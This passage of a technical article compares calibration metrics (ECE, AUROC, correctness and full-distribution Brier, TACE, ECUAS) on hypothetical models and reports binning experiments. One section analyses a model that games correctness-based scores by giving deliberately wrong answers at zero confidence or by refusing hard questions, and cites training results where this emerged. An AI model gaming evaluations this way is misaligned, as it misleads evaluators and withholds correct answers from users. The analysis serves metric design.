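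$$0.5 \times 0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.104 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{4}{3}(0.10355) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.385) = 0.395.$$

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Correctness Brier | Full-distribution Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.151 | **0.334** |
| B | 60% | **0** | 0.50 | 0.240 | 0.587 |
| C | 50% | 0.35 | **1** | 0.185 | 0.580 |
| D | 61.5% | **0** | 0.89 | **0.104** | 0.395 |

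Bold marks the best value in each metric column. The ECE figures are the same for any choice of five or more equal-width bins, because each model's two confidence levels are far enough apart to fall in different bins.

Splitting the correctness scores into Murphy's three parts helps to explain the rankings. For A, reliability is $0.6 \times 0.05^2 + 0.4 \times 0.10^2 = 0.0055$. Its groups have accuracies of 0.90 and 0.65 against 0.80 overall, so resolution is $0.6 \times 0.10^2 + 0.4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.015$. Uncertainty is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The same steps for the other models give:

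| Model | Reliability | − Resolution | + Uncertainty | = Correctness Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0055 | 0.0150 | 0.1600 | 0.1505 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| C | 0.1850 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.1850 |
| D | 0 | 0.1332 | 0.2368 | 0.1036 |

### ECE ranks B above A, and AUROC ranks C above A

ECE ranks B (0) ahead of A (0.07), even though A gets 20 more questions right and only A's confidence gives any indication of which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence before and after reasoning, warns about this kind of flat confidence. B's 0.60 could also be far too low in one subject and far too high in another. Because such errors cancel in an overall average, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) check calibration within each subject category in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*.

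ECE can get worse when a model that always states the same confidence becomes more accurate. Yang and colleagues show that a model with constant confidence $q$ and accuracy $a$ has an ECE of $|a - q|$ and a correctness Brier score of $q^2 + a(1-2q)$. If B's accuracy rose from 60% to 80% and it still stated 0.60, its ECE would worsen from 0 to 0.20, while its correctness Brier score would improve from 0.24 to 0.20.

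The correctness Brier score ranks A above B, 0.151 against 0.240, which is the sensible order. But most of the 0.0895 difference, 0.080, comes from the uncertainty term, which depends only on accuracy. A's resolution adds 0.015 to its lead, and its slight miscalibration takes away 0.0055. B is therefore better calibrated than A, even though its Brier score is worse.

Model C has a perfect AUROC but is wrong half the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) observes that confidence could prove an answer correct only if AUROC were 1. C meets that condition, yet every answer it gives with 60% confidence is wrong. A again has the better correctness Brier score, 0.151 against C's 0.185. C's resolution of 0.25 is the highest possible at its accuracy and exactly cancels its uncertainty, so its entire Brier score comes from miscalibration.

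There is still a reasonable case for C in systems that reject answers below a confidence threshold. Traub, Bungert and colleagues study such systems in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). They object that the Brier score mixes ranking with calibration, when only ranking and accuracy matter for that task. Rejecting C's answers below 0.75 would catch all 50 mistakes, and C's poor calibration would do no harm. But finding that threshold requires enough graded answers, and applying it leaves half the questions unanswered. Traub and colleagues don't recommend AUROC for this task either, because it ignores how many mistakes the model makes.

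C also shows a problem with the correctness Brier score. Changing its confidence from 0.90 to 1 on the right answers and from 0.60 to 0 on the wrong ones would give it a perfect score of zero, even though half its answers would still be wrong.

### Model D beats A on every metric but one

A gets 18.5 more questions right than D, which guesses on half the exam. But D has the better ECE (0 against 0.07), AUROC (0.89 against 0.69) and correctness Brier score (0.104 against 0.151), so a paper that reported all three would present D as the clear winner.

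The average score for each group of answers explains the result:

| Group | Share right | Correctness Brier | Full-distribution Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60 answers at 0.95 | 90% | 0.0925 | 0.190 |
| A, 40 answers at 0.75 | 65% | 0.2375 | 0.550 |
| D, 50 answers at 0.98 | 98% | 0.0196 | 0.039 |
| D, 50 guesses at 0.25 | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.750 |

The correctness Brier score penalizes a blind guess less than an answer that is right 65% of the time. A's overconfidence is only a small part of the reason. If A stated 0.65 for those 40 answers, their average penalty would still be $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$, compared with 0.1875 for a blind guess. When the stated confidence equals the chance $q$ of being right, the expected penalty is $q(1-q)$, which is more than 0.1875 whenever $q$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Even with perfect calibration, A would score 0.145, so correcting its confidences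 can't close the gap to D.

This affects how benchmarks should treat refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a four-option test of stated confidence, uses a Brier score of 0.1875 as its baseline for calibrated guessing. It scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, to stop models from improving their results by refusing hard questions. But if a model has a 50% chance of being right and says so, its expected score is 0.25, compared with 0.1875 for a refusal. Lower scores are better, so the model can still improve its result by refusing.

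Murphy's decomposition explains the same result over the whole test. D's lower accuracy counts against it by making its uncertainty term 0.077 higher than A's. But D's resolution is 0.118 higher, because its two groups, one 98% right and the other 25% right, differ far more in accuracy than A's two groups do. Half of D's resolution comes from the group that is 25% right, where its confidence is low. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports a related limitation of the Brier score in a simulated problem with four equally likely classes. When the class frequencies changed, the Brier score of the top answer hardly rose in the region where the classes overlapped most and a classifier is close to guessing.

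Suppose D now studies the material it had been guessing on, gets 65% of those 50 questions right, and honestly states 0.65 for each:

| | D as it was | D after studying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.5% | 81.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Correctness Brier | 0.104 | 0.124 |
| Full-distribution Brier | 0.395 | 0.288 |

D has learned a lot and stayed perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC and correctness Brier score get worse, its ECE stays the same, and only its full-distribution score improves.

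As in the earlier test with trick questions, AUROC falls because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) describe the reverse case, in which a method that lowers an image classifier's accuracy may add failures that are easy to detect and so raise AUROC. They note that reporting accuracy as well makes the effect visible, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each number.

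These cases don't show how often this happens with real models. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) rejects the argument that AUROC rewards inaccuracy, and attributes it to artificial examples. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, and the model with the highest AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. This is good evidence against a general bias towards weak models, but much weaker evidence about any particular pair, because a correlation near zero leaves room for many pairs in which the less accurate model has the higher AUROC. Language models on hard exams may also resemble D more than image classifiers do, since they can do well in one subject and poorly in another.

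Model A ranks first on the full-distribution score, with 0.334 against D's 0.395, because a blind guess scores 0.75 on it instead of 0.1875. A improves on a blind guess by 0.416, D by 0.355, C by 0.170 and B by 0.163.

A's score is lower than D's however the unused probability is spread. In the worst case for A, all of its unused probability on every question goes to a single wrong option, and its score rises to 0.377, which is still below D's best possible score of 0.394. D has almost nothing to redistribute, because a top probability of 0.25 among four options means that all four are equal. The order of B and C does depend on the assumption of an even spread, and their difference of 0.007 means little.

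A good full-distribution score guarantees a good correctness score, but not vice versa. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves that the squared error summed over all the options is never smaller than the squared error of the top answer's confidence. D, for example, has a correctness score of 0.104 but a full-distribution score of 0.395.

Comparing A and D by correctness is much like comparing forecasters who predicted different things. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) gives a medical example in which a biased prediction of osteoporosis gets a median Brier score of 0.064 and a perfect prediction of smoking gets 0.168. The perfect prediction scores worse because smoking is harder to predict. Similarly, D's correctness is easier to predict on half the exam, because its random guesses are wrong three times out of four.

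*Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (2024) objects that strictly proper scores, such as the full-distribution Brier score, can give a wrong prediction a better score than a right one. Suppose the first option is true. A forecast of 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 and 0 picks it and scores 0.65. A forecast of 0.48, 0.52, 0 and 0 picks the second option and gets a better score, 0.54. That score is defensible as a judgement of the probabilities, because the second forecast gave the true option more probability. But a user who sees only the chosen answer gets the wrong one, which is a good reason to report accuracy next to any Brier score. Whether such a user should prefer A or D depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether someone else can handle the questions on which D guesses.

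### TACE repeats the ECE ranking

TACE scores each option letter separately. Suppose that each model chooses the four letters equally often and is equally accurate on each, that no bin mixes answers from different confidence groups, and that the right answers in each group are spread evenly over its bins.

With a threshold of 0.2, TACE counts only the chosen options for A, B and C, because the highest probability any of them gives to another option is 0.133. Each bin holds the same number of answers, so a group with more answers fills more bins, and a plain average over the bins weights each group by its size, as in ECE. TACE is therefore 0.07 for A, 0 for B and 0.35 for C. When D guesses, all four options have a probability of 0.25 and pass the threshold. Each is right a quarter of the time, so D's TACE is also 0.

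With a threshold of 0.01, one of Nixon and colleagues' two example values, TACE is half of ECE, at 0.035 for A and 0.175 for C. If a model assigns its chosen option 0.05 too much probability, the other three options together get 0.05 too little. Including those three doubles the total error, but at this threshold TACE averages it over four probabilities per question instead of one. At either threshold, B and D tie for first, followed by A and then C, so TACE adds nothing to ECE on these four models.

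The threshold also creates a fault that ECE does not have. Consider an uninformative prediction that gives each of 1,000 image classes a probability of 0.001. All of these probabilities are below 0.01, so TACE excludes them and returns either an error or a perfect zero, depending on how the code handles an empty set. The full-distribution Brier score is 0.999, close to what a model would get for giving the true class no probability and spreading it evenly over the others.

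TACE also fails to penalize a worse forecast. A model could put 0.009 on each of 111 wrong classes and spread the remaining 0.001 over the other 889, including the true class. It has practically ruled out the true class, and its full-distribution score is 1.009, but TACE again excludes every probability because all of them are below 0.01. This can't happen on a four-option exam, where the largest probability is always at least 0.25. It requires more than 100 classes, and according to Lane, that is the range in which the inventors of TACE recommend using a threshold.

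### A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0

A fifth model could answer every question with an option it knows to be false and state a confidence of 0. Confidence and outcome would both be 0 each time, so its correctness Brier score and ECE would both be 0, the best possible. AUROC would be undefined, because there would be no right answers to pair with the wrong ones. The model would match or beat A, B, C and D on both the Brier score and ECE while getting every question wrong.

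If it spreads its probability evenly over the three remaining options, its full-distribution score is

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = 0.667.$$

That score is fair. It is slightly better than the 0.75 of a blind guess, because the model correctly ruled out one option, but worse than the scores of all four models above.

A model can also do this selectively. Suppose A keeps its 60 more confident answers and replaces the other 40 with deliberately wrong ones at confidence 0:

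| | A as it was | A after replacing 40 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 54% |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Correctness Brier | 0.151 | 0.056 |
| Full-distribution Brier | 0.334 | 0.381 |

A has replaced 26 right answers with deliberate mistakes, and all three metrics that depend on correctness have improved. Such a replacement would improve the correctness Brier score on any question where the model is unsure, because an honest answer incurs a penalty of $q(1-q)$ and a deliberate mistake incurs none.

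The trick works only if the model states its confidence separately from choosing its answer. If a researcher instead takes the most probable option as the answer and its probability as the confidence, confidence on a four-option question can't fall below 0.25. On an open question with stated confidence, the model doesn't need to know a false answer, because "Unknown" works as well if the grader marks it wrong.

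A model has no particular reason to behave like this unless it is trained on its Brier score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model might learn to give answers certain to be wrong, and proves that adding a point for each correct answer removes the incentive. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on the correctness Brier score alone. It got 0.03% of easy mathematics questions right, whereas the same model trained only to be correct got 95%.

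## What the scores mean for decisions

A user who sees a model's answer and its confidence has to decide whether to rely on the answer. Assigning a loss to each kind of mistake the user can make shows what improves a model's score on each metric, and which users should prefer Model A and which Model D.

### The Brier score as an average over users

Suppose a user accepts an answer if its confidence $c$ is at least a threshold $t$, and rejects it otherwise. The user's loss is $t$ for accepting a wrong answer, $1-t$ for rejecting a right one, and zero otherwise. With $t = 0.9$, accepting a wrong answer is therefore nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected loss is $(1-p)t$ for accepting it and $p(1-t)$ for rejecting it. Accepting has the lower expected loss exactly when $p > t$, so $t$ is the right threshold for these losses.

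Now imagine many users, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the answer is wrong, everyone with a threshold up to $c$ accepts it and loses $t$. If it is right, everyone with a threshold above $c$ rejects it and loses $1-t$. Doubling the average cost gives

$$2\int_0^c t\,dt = c^2 \quad\text{(wrong answer)}, \qquad 2\int_c^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-c)^2 \quad\text{(right answer)}.$$

Both equal $(c-z)^2$, where $z$ is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, so the correctness Brier score is twice the average loss to these users. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the result back to 1966.

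The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, which is an assumption about who the users are. Baranovski (2026) points out in *One Curve, Different Weights* that a threshold of 0.9 counts as much as one of 0.05, even for someone who uses only one of them. The logarithmic score uses the same costs but weights each threshold $t$ by $1/(t(1-t))$, so a threshold of 0.99 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. For this reason, Ferrer and Ramos prefer it to the Brier score for high-stakes uses.

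AUROC is also an average, but over users who accept the 10% of answers with the highest confidence, the top 20%, and so on, with every percentage counting equally. Baranovski proves that AUROC is one half plus the average, over these users, of the share of right answers each accepts minus the share of wrong answers each accepts. That suits someone who can only use a fixed number of answers. The drawback for anyone who decides answer by answer is that the confidence marking the top 20% differs between models, so AUROC gives different weights for each model to how harmful a wrong answer might be.

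ECE has no interpretation of this kind. Ferrer and Ramos show that the absolute gap it uses can't be derived from any proper score.

### Judging a system and diagnosing it

Ferrer and Ramos base their argument on this link to decisions. They define a proper score as the loss from the decisions someone would make by taking the model's probabilities at face value and minimizing expected loss. A system with a lower score therefore has better probabilities for those decisions, regardless of its calibration error. For this reason, they limit calibration metrics to development.

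To show a developer whether recalibration is worth the trouble, they propose calibration loss, the improvement in a proper score that it brings:

$$\text{calibration loss} = \text{score before recalibration} - \text{score after recalibration}.$$

Perfect recalibration would remove less than 4% of Model A's correctness Brier score and all of Model C's. Calibration loss is the amount by which recalibration lowers a score, so unlike ECE, it is in the same units as the score the developer wants to improve. However, it depends on the recalibration method. In a simulation with 400 cases, Ferrer and Ramos found that a method based on bins worsened probabilities that were already calibrated, which gave a negative calibration loss. The recalibration method should learn its correction from data other than the answers used to measure the improvement.

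They also claim that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful. It is easy to see that it isn't sufficient, because Model B is perfectly calibrated but a user can only accept all of its answers or none.

Ferrer and Ramos compare two image classifiers using a normalized logarithmic score, where lower is better and a forecaster who always states the class frequencies scores 1. ResNet-20 scores 0.101 after recalibration. RepVGG, a much larger network, scores 0.092 without recalibration, even though about 20% of its score comes from miscalibration. RepVGG also makes fewer errors. But when the user can reject an answer at a tenth of the cost of an error, the two perform almost equally, with normalized costs of 0.309 for RepVGG and 0.311 for ResNet-20. Recalibrating RepVGG lowers its cost to 0.239. A miscalibrated system can therefore be the better of two, but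 here miscalibration removed nearly all of RepVGG's advantage in the one task where users act on confidence.

Severe miscalibration can make a good system useless. When Ferrer and Ramos had GPT-2 classify texts as positive or negative, about half of its answers were wrong before recalibration and only 11% were wrong after it. In a test of whether two recordings came from the same speaker, miscalibration made a system's logarithmic score almost twice as bad as the constant forecaster's. Recalibration reduced that score by more than 99%. Before recalibration, the system's ECE on its chosen answers was only 0.018, which most readers would take as a sign of good calibration.

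If a system is calibrated, a user who sees only its confidences can do no better than to treat them as the probabilities that its answers are correct. This makes it hard to agree with Ferrer and Ramos that reporting calibration has no practical role once a system can no longer be changed. A user who accepts Model A's 60 answers at 0.95 will expect three mistakes and get six, and A's Brier score doesn't show this discrepancy. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* recommends reporting calibration and a measure of practical utility next to the Brier score. That seems right for someone who has to plan around the errors of a system they already have, although Ferrer and Ramos's argument still holds for choosing between two systems.

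### Model A or Model D when the user can abstain

The losses behind the correctness Brier score count rejecting a wrong answer as a complete success, even though the user still has no answer. A more realistic scheme assigns a loss of 1 to accepting a wrong answer, 0 to accepting a right one, and $\gamma$ to abstaining, whether or not the rejected answer was right. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, ten abstentions are as bad as one accepted mistake.

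*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scheme for factual questions. With a required confidence of $\tau$, a right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one loses $\tau$, and abstaining earns zero. Setting $\gamma = 1-\tau$ gives the same decisions, because under both schemes a user should accept an answer when its chance of being wrong is below $\gamma$.

Suppose users take the stated confidences of A and D at face value and accept an answer when $1-c \le \gamma$. If $\gamma$ is below 0.02, they reject every answer from both models. Once $\gamma$ reaches 0.02, they accept D's 50 confident answers, one of which is wrong, and abstain on the rest, so D's loss is $1 + 50\gamma$ per 100 questions. At 0.05 they also accept A's 60 more confident answers, six of which are wrong, so A's loss is $6 + 40\gamma$. At 0.25 they accept all of A's answers, including 20 mistakes,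 so A's loss is 20. They accept D's guesses only once $\gamma$ reaches 0.75, and D's loss is then 38.5, the number of mistakes in all its answers.

| Cost of abstaining ($\gamma$) | Cost of A per 100 questions | Cost of D per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 10 | **6** |
| 0.20 | 14 | **11** |
| 0.30 | 20 | **16** |
| 0.38 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | **20** | 26 |
| 0.80 | **20** | 38.5 |

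D is the better choice for every $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.38, and A is better for every higher value. Someone checking drug doses should choose D, even though it guesses on half the exam, because a mistake is far worse for them than having to look the answer up. Someone who wants a reasonable first draft of every answer should choose A.

Recalibrating A would not move the crossing point, because at $\gamma = 0.38$ users should accept all of A's answers anyway. A's overconfidence does hurt them at $\gamma = 0.30$, where they accept 40 answers that are wrong 35% of the time. Their loss from the mistakes is 14, whereas abstaining on those answers would have given a loss of 12.

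With $t = 1-\gamma$, the two cost schemes differ by exactly $\gamma$ for each wrong answer, accepted or not. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the total cost under the scheme behind the correctness Brier score is 10 for A and 6.75 for D. Adding 0.5 for each of A's 20 wrong answers and D's 38.5 gives the 20 and 26 in the table. The correctness Brier score ranks D first because it leaves out this added cost.

The full-distribution Brier score includes it. If a model spreads its unused probability evenly over the other three options, its full-distribution score is exactly twice its abstention cost per question, averaged evenly over $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.75. That average is 0.167 for A and 0.197 for D, so their scores are 0.334 and 0.395. A is the better choice on average over these users, but the average doesn't help the person checking drug doses, whose cost would be 10 with A and 6 with D.

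### Scoring the answer and its confidence together

Open questions rule out the full-distribution Brier score. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, average the abstention cost directly, which takes only a confidence and a grade for each answer. ECUAS stands for the expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems, meaning systems that give an answer together with a measure of how uncertain it is. Write $C_\gamma$ for the cost of one answer to a user with abstention cost $\gamma$, and $u$ for the largest uncertainty a top answer can have, which is $1 - 1/K$ with $K$ options. The score for the answer is

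$$\frac{n+1}{u^{\,n+1}}\int_0^{u} \gamma^{\,n-1}\, C_\gamma\, d\gamma,$$

and ECUAS is the mean over the test, with lower values being better.

The number $n$ determines how much weight each user gets. With $n = 1$, all users count equally. With $n = 0$, the weight is proportional to $1/\gamma$, which favours users for whom abstaining is much less harmful than a mistake. Estienne and colleagues recommend this setting for high-stakes uses. As $n$ grows, the score approaches the plain error rate.

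For $n = 1$ and a very large number of possible answers, the integral works out to

$$(c-z)^2 + (1-z),$$

which is the repaired loss of Lu and colleagues. Their added penalty of 1 for a wrong answer therefore has a concrete meaning. It is what appears when users pay for abstaining even if the rejected answer was wrong. On a four-option exam with the unused probability spread evenly, ECUAS with $n = 1$ is just the full-distribution Brier score multiplied by 4/3.

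Applied to the two models, ECUAS gives opposite rankings for different values of $n$:

| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| ECUAS, $n = 0$ | 0.595 | **0.562** |
| ECUAS, $n = 1$ | **0.445** | 0.526 |

Both versions are proper scores, and the disagreement is the one in the cost table, summarized with different weights.

Estienne and colleagues intend ECUAS to replace the area under the risk-coverage curve, a common metric for systems that can reject answers. The curve plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share accepted, as answers are accepted in order of confidence. The area reflects both accuracy and ranking, but like AUROC it can't detect overconfidence that would lead a user to accept too many answers.

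The difference appears in a test on 455 trivia questions with hand-graded answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the area was nearly the same whether confidence came from token probabilities (0.025) or from the model's stated number (0.024). ECUAS with $n = 0$ was 0.272 for token probabilities and 0.462 for stated numbers, so a cautious user would do much worse with the stated numbers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the better kind of confidence depended on $n$. Stated numbers were slightly better for $n = 1$ (0.113 against 0.121) and far worse for $n = 0$ (0.503 against 0.213). Ministral, a smaller model, did better with P(True) than with token probabilities or stated numbers at both values of $n$.

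ECUAS is based on the assumption that users treat a model's confidence as the probability that its answer is correct. Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit someone who plans to choose a threshold by testing on graded answers. For example, at $\gamma = 0.5$, a user who trusts Model C's confidences accepts all 50 of its mistakes and incurs a penalty of 50 per 100 questions. A user who has learned to reject answers with confidence below 0.75 incurs a penalty of 25.

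*BAS* (2026) also scores answer-or-abstain decisions, but its penalty for a wrong answer at threshold $t$ is $t/(1-t)$, and abstaining scores zero. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 99 at 0.99, so the high thresholds of very cautious users can dominate an average over thresholds, as they do in the logarithmic score.

### Limiting the average to plausible costs

The problem of irrelevant users also arises in medicine. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes a condition that affects 20% of patients. It is fatal if missed, but a fairly harmless treatment cures it. One test catches 95% of cases but also flags half of the healthy patients. Another flags only 5% of the healthy patients but misses half of the cases. Any sensible doctor would choose the first test. If each test result is read as a forecast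 of 0 or 1, the Brier score is 0.41 for the first test and 0.14 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favors the second test.

The proposed alternative is net benefit, which fixes the risk $t$ at which a doctor would treat:

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{share of true positives} - \frac{t}{1-t} \times \text{share of false positives}.$$

Both shares are of all patients, and a higher net benefit is better. At a threshold of 5%, a missed case counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The first test then has a net benefit of 0.169 and the second 0.098. Treating everybody has a net benefit of 0.158, which is better than the second test's.

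This criticism also applies to the full-distribution Brier score. The accuracy problem of the correctness score doesn't arise here, because both tests predict the same disease in the same patients. The Brier score is misleading in this case because it averages over treatment thresholds that no doctor would use for this disease, such as 50% or 90% risk. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes that at any single threshold, the model with the highest net benefit also has the lowest cost, which is the quantity the Brier score averages. The dispute is therefore only about which thresholds to include.

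Flores and colleagues answer it by averaging over a range from $a$ to $b$ that someone who knows the application considers plausible. The calculation is almost as easy as for the ordinary Brier score. Move any confidence below $a$ up to $a$ and any above $b$ down to $b$, and call the result $\tilde c$. Do the same to the outcome $z$ to get $\tilde z$. Then

$$\text{bounded Brier score} = \frac{1}{b-a}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \bigl[(z_i - \tilde c_i)^2 - (z_i - \tilde z_i)^2\bigr],$$

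which is twice the average cost over the chosen range. (Their main theorem leaves out the factor of two, but their proof has it, and it does not affect rankings.) In medical use, $c$ is the predicted risk and $z$ records whether the patient has the disease.

The bounded score is proper but not strictly proper. With decision thresholds from 0.05 to 0.20, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.9 get the same score, because every user with a threshold in that range would act on either forecast.

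Flores and colleagues repeated the clinical simulation with thresholds from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now had the best score of the eight strategies, 0.12, against 0.18 for the specific test. The ranking matched that of net benefit at a 5% threshold, except for treating everybody. That strategy did worse on the bounded score because its net benefit falls to zero at a threshold of 20%, the top of the range.

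They also tried the method on breast cancer data. Guidelines recommend offering women preventive treatment at risk thresholds ranging from 1.66% to 3%. One model, trained for a 2% threshold, had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four tested (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best bounded score over that range (0.000545, against 0.000662). Its poor predictions at higher risks would not have changed any treatment decision under those guidelines.

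Flores and colleagues developed their score for yes-or-no events and left problems with several classes to future work, but the same restriction is easy to apply to the penalty for abstaining, $\gamma$. If a user knows only that $\gamma$ lies between 0.05 and 0.25, the average total penalty per 100 questions is 12 for Model A and 8.5 for Model D. If $\gamma$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 20 for A and 26 for D. A developer could make either model look better by picking the range after seeing the results, so whoever runs the comparison should fix the range first and justify it from the intended use.

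## Experiments on the metrics themselves: bins, thresholds and recalibration

A researcher who reports ECE chooses how many bins to use and where to put their boundaries, and this choice can favour one model over another. Narrow bins hold few answers, so chance makes even a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Wide bins let overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, which hides miscalibration.

### Sampling noise and cancellation

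Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 80% confidence, and all ten fall in one bin. Eight of them should be right, but the chance of exactly eight is only 30%. Seven or nine right answers produce a gap of 0.1, and six or ten produce a gap of 0.2. If $X$ is the number of right answers, the average gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|X/10 - 0.8\bigr| \approx 0.097.$$

A model whose bins all look like this has an expected ECE of about 0.10, although its true calibration error is zero. The average gap shrinks as the bins fill up, but it also depends on the confidence:

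| Answers in the bin | Confidence 0.5 | Confidence 0.8 | Confidence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.097 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

With 100 answers per bin, a calibrated model that is right half the time has more than twice the expected ECE of a calibrated model that is right 95% of the time. Ashukha and colleagues give unequal biases like these as one reason the ECEs of different models may not be comparable.

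The problem is worst on small tests. The 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, have 60 problems in total, so ten bins hold an average of six each. *BAS* reports an ECE of 0.072 for GPT-oss on these problems, with an uncertainty of 0.062.

Cancellation within a bin can be just as severe. Nixon and colleagues constructed 1,000 predictions, of which 450 have confidence 0.52 and are all wrong, while 550 have confidence 0.58 and are all right. With ten bins, all the predictions fall in one bin, with mean confidence 0.553 and accuracy 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. Cutting each bin in half separates the two groups and raises ECE to 0.465. The correctness Brier score is 0.219 with either set of bins.

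Fujisawa and Futami (2024), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification*, worked out how to balance noise against cancellation. With $B$ equal-width bins and $n$ answers, they bound the distance between the binned ECE and the true calibration error by a quantity of the order

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{B}{n}},$$

where $L$ limits how steeply accuracy can change with confidence. More bins reduce the cancellation term on the left and increase the noise term on the right. The best number of bins grows like $n^{1/3}$, and the bound then shrinks at roughly the rate $n^{-1/3}$. Halving it therefore takes about eight times as many questions. The Brier score is an ordinary average, so four times as many questions are enough to halve its sampling error.

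### Whether the choice of bins changes the ranking

An error in ECE would do little harm if it were the same for every model, because the ranking would not change. Nixon and colleagues tested whether rankings stay the same when the number of bins changes. They took eight ways of recalibrating an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ranked them with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.37 for metrics with equal-width bins and 0.59 for metrics with equal-count bins.

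They also ranked the eight methods with 32 variants of calibration error, and six of the eight came first on at least one variant. Temperature scaling ranked first on ordinary ECE but fifth when the only change was from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of predictions. Another method replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, separately for each class. It ranked first when the metric averaged absolute gaps within each class and last when the metric used squared gaps. Agreement between variants was no better for ten networks of the same architecture trained on handwritten digits, where the average correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.35.

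TACE also requires a choice of threshold. Ashukha and colleagues found that it gave unstable rankings of ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The rankings were unstable even after recalibration had set each ensemble's temperature to its optimum. TACE counts only probabilities above the threshold, so changing the threshold can affect some ensembles more than others. If one ensemble's errors lie mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, raising the threshold to 0.01 removes them from the score, but the errors of an ensemble that misjudges larger probabilities remain.

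These image classifiers are now of historical interest. The evidence from newer models is less alarming, although ECE itself still moves a lot. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three favourite numbers covered between 78% and 92% of its answers, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of them. When confidences cluster like this, a small shift in a bin boundary can move hundreds of answers. Two of the models had these ECEs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects:

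| | 10 equal-width bins | 15 equal-width bins | 20 equal-width bins | 10 equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | 0.078 |

Going from ten bins to twenty raises GPT-5.2's ECE by 24%, although the paper's text gives the increase as about 13%. GPT-5.2 has a lower ECE than LLaMA under every binning in the table. But a reader who took GPT-5.2's 0.082 from one paper and LLaMA's 0.078 from another that used different bins would conclude that LLaMA has the lower ECE.

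Dai and Wang also found that asking for a confidence from 0 to 20 gave a lower ECE than asking for one from 0 to 100, whichever number of bins they used. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-count bins and sets their number by a formula, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 questions. Other rules led to the same conclusions on tests of at least 500 questions. In image segmentation, where a network classifies every pixel, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that the ranking of recalibration methods was stable between 20 and 50 bins.

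This problem therefore probably doesn't affect large differences in ECE on reasonably long tests. A difference of 0.02 or 0.03 is no larger than the changes that binning alone produced for GPT-5.2, so it shouldn't be used to rank models unless it persists under several binnings.

### What the repaired measures repair

In 2019, Kumar, Liang and Ma proposed a correction for sampling noise. It works on squared gaps, because the noise in a squared gap is easy to estimate. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers, the corrected term is

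$$(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}.$$

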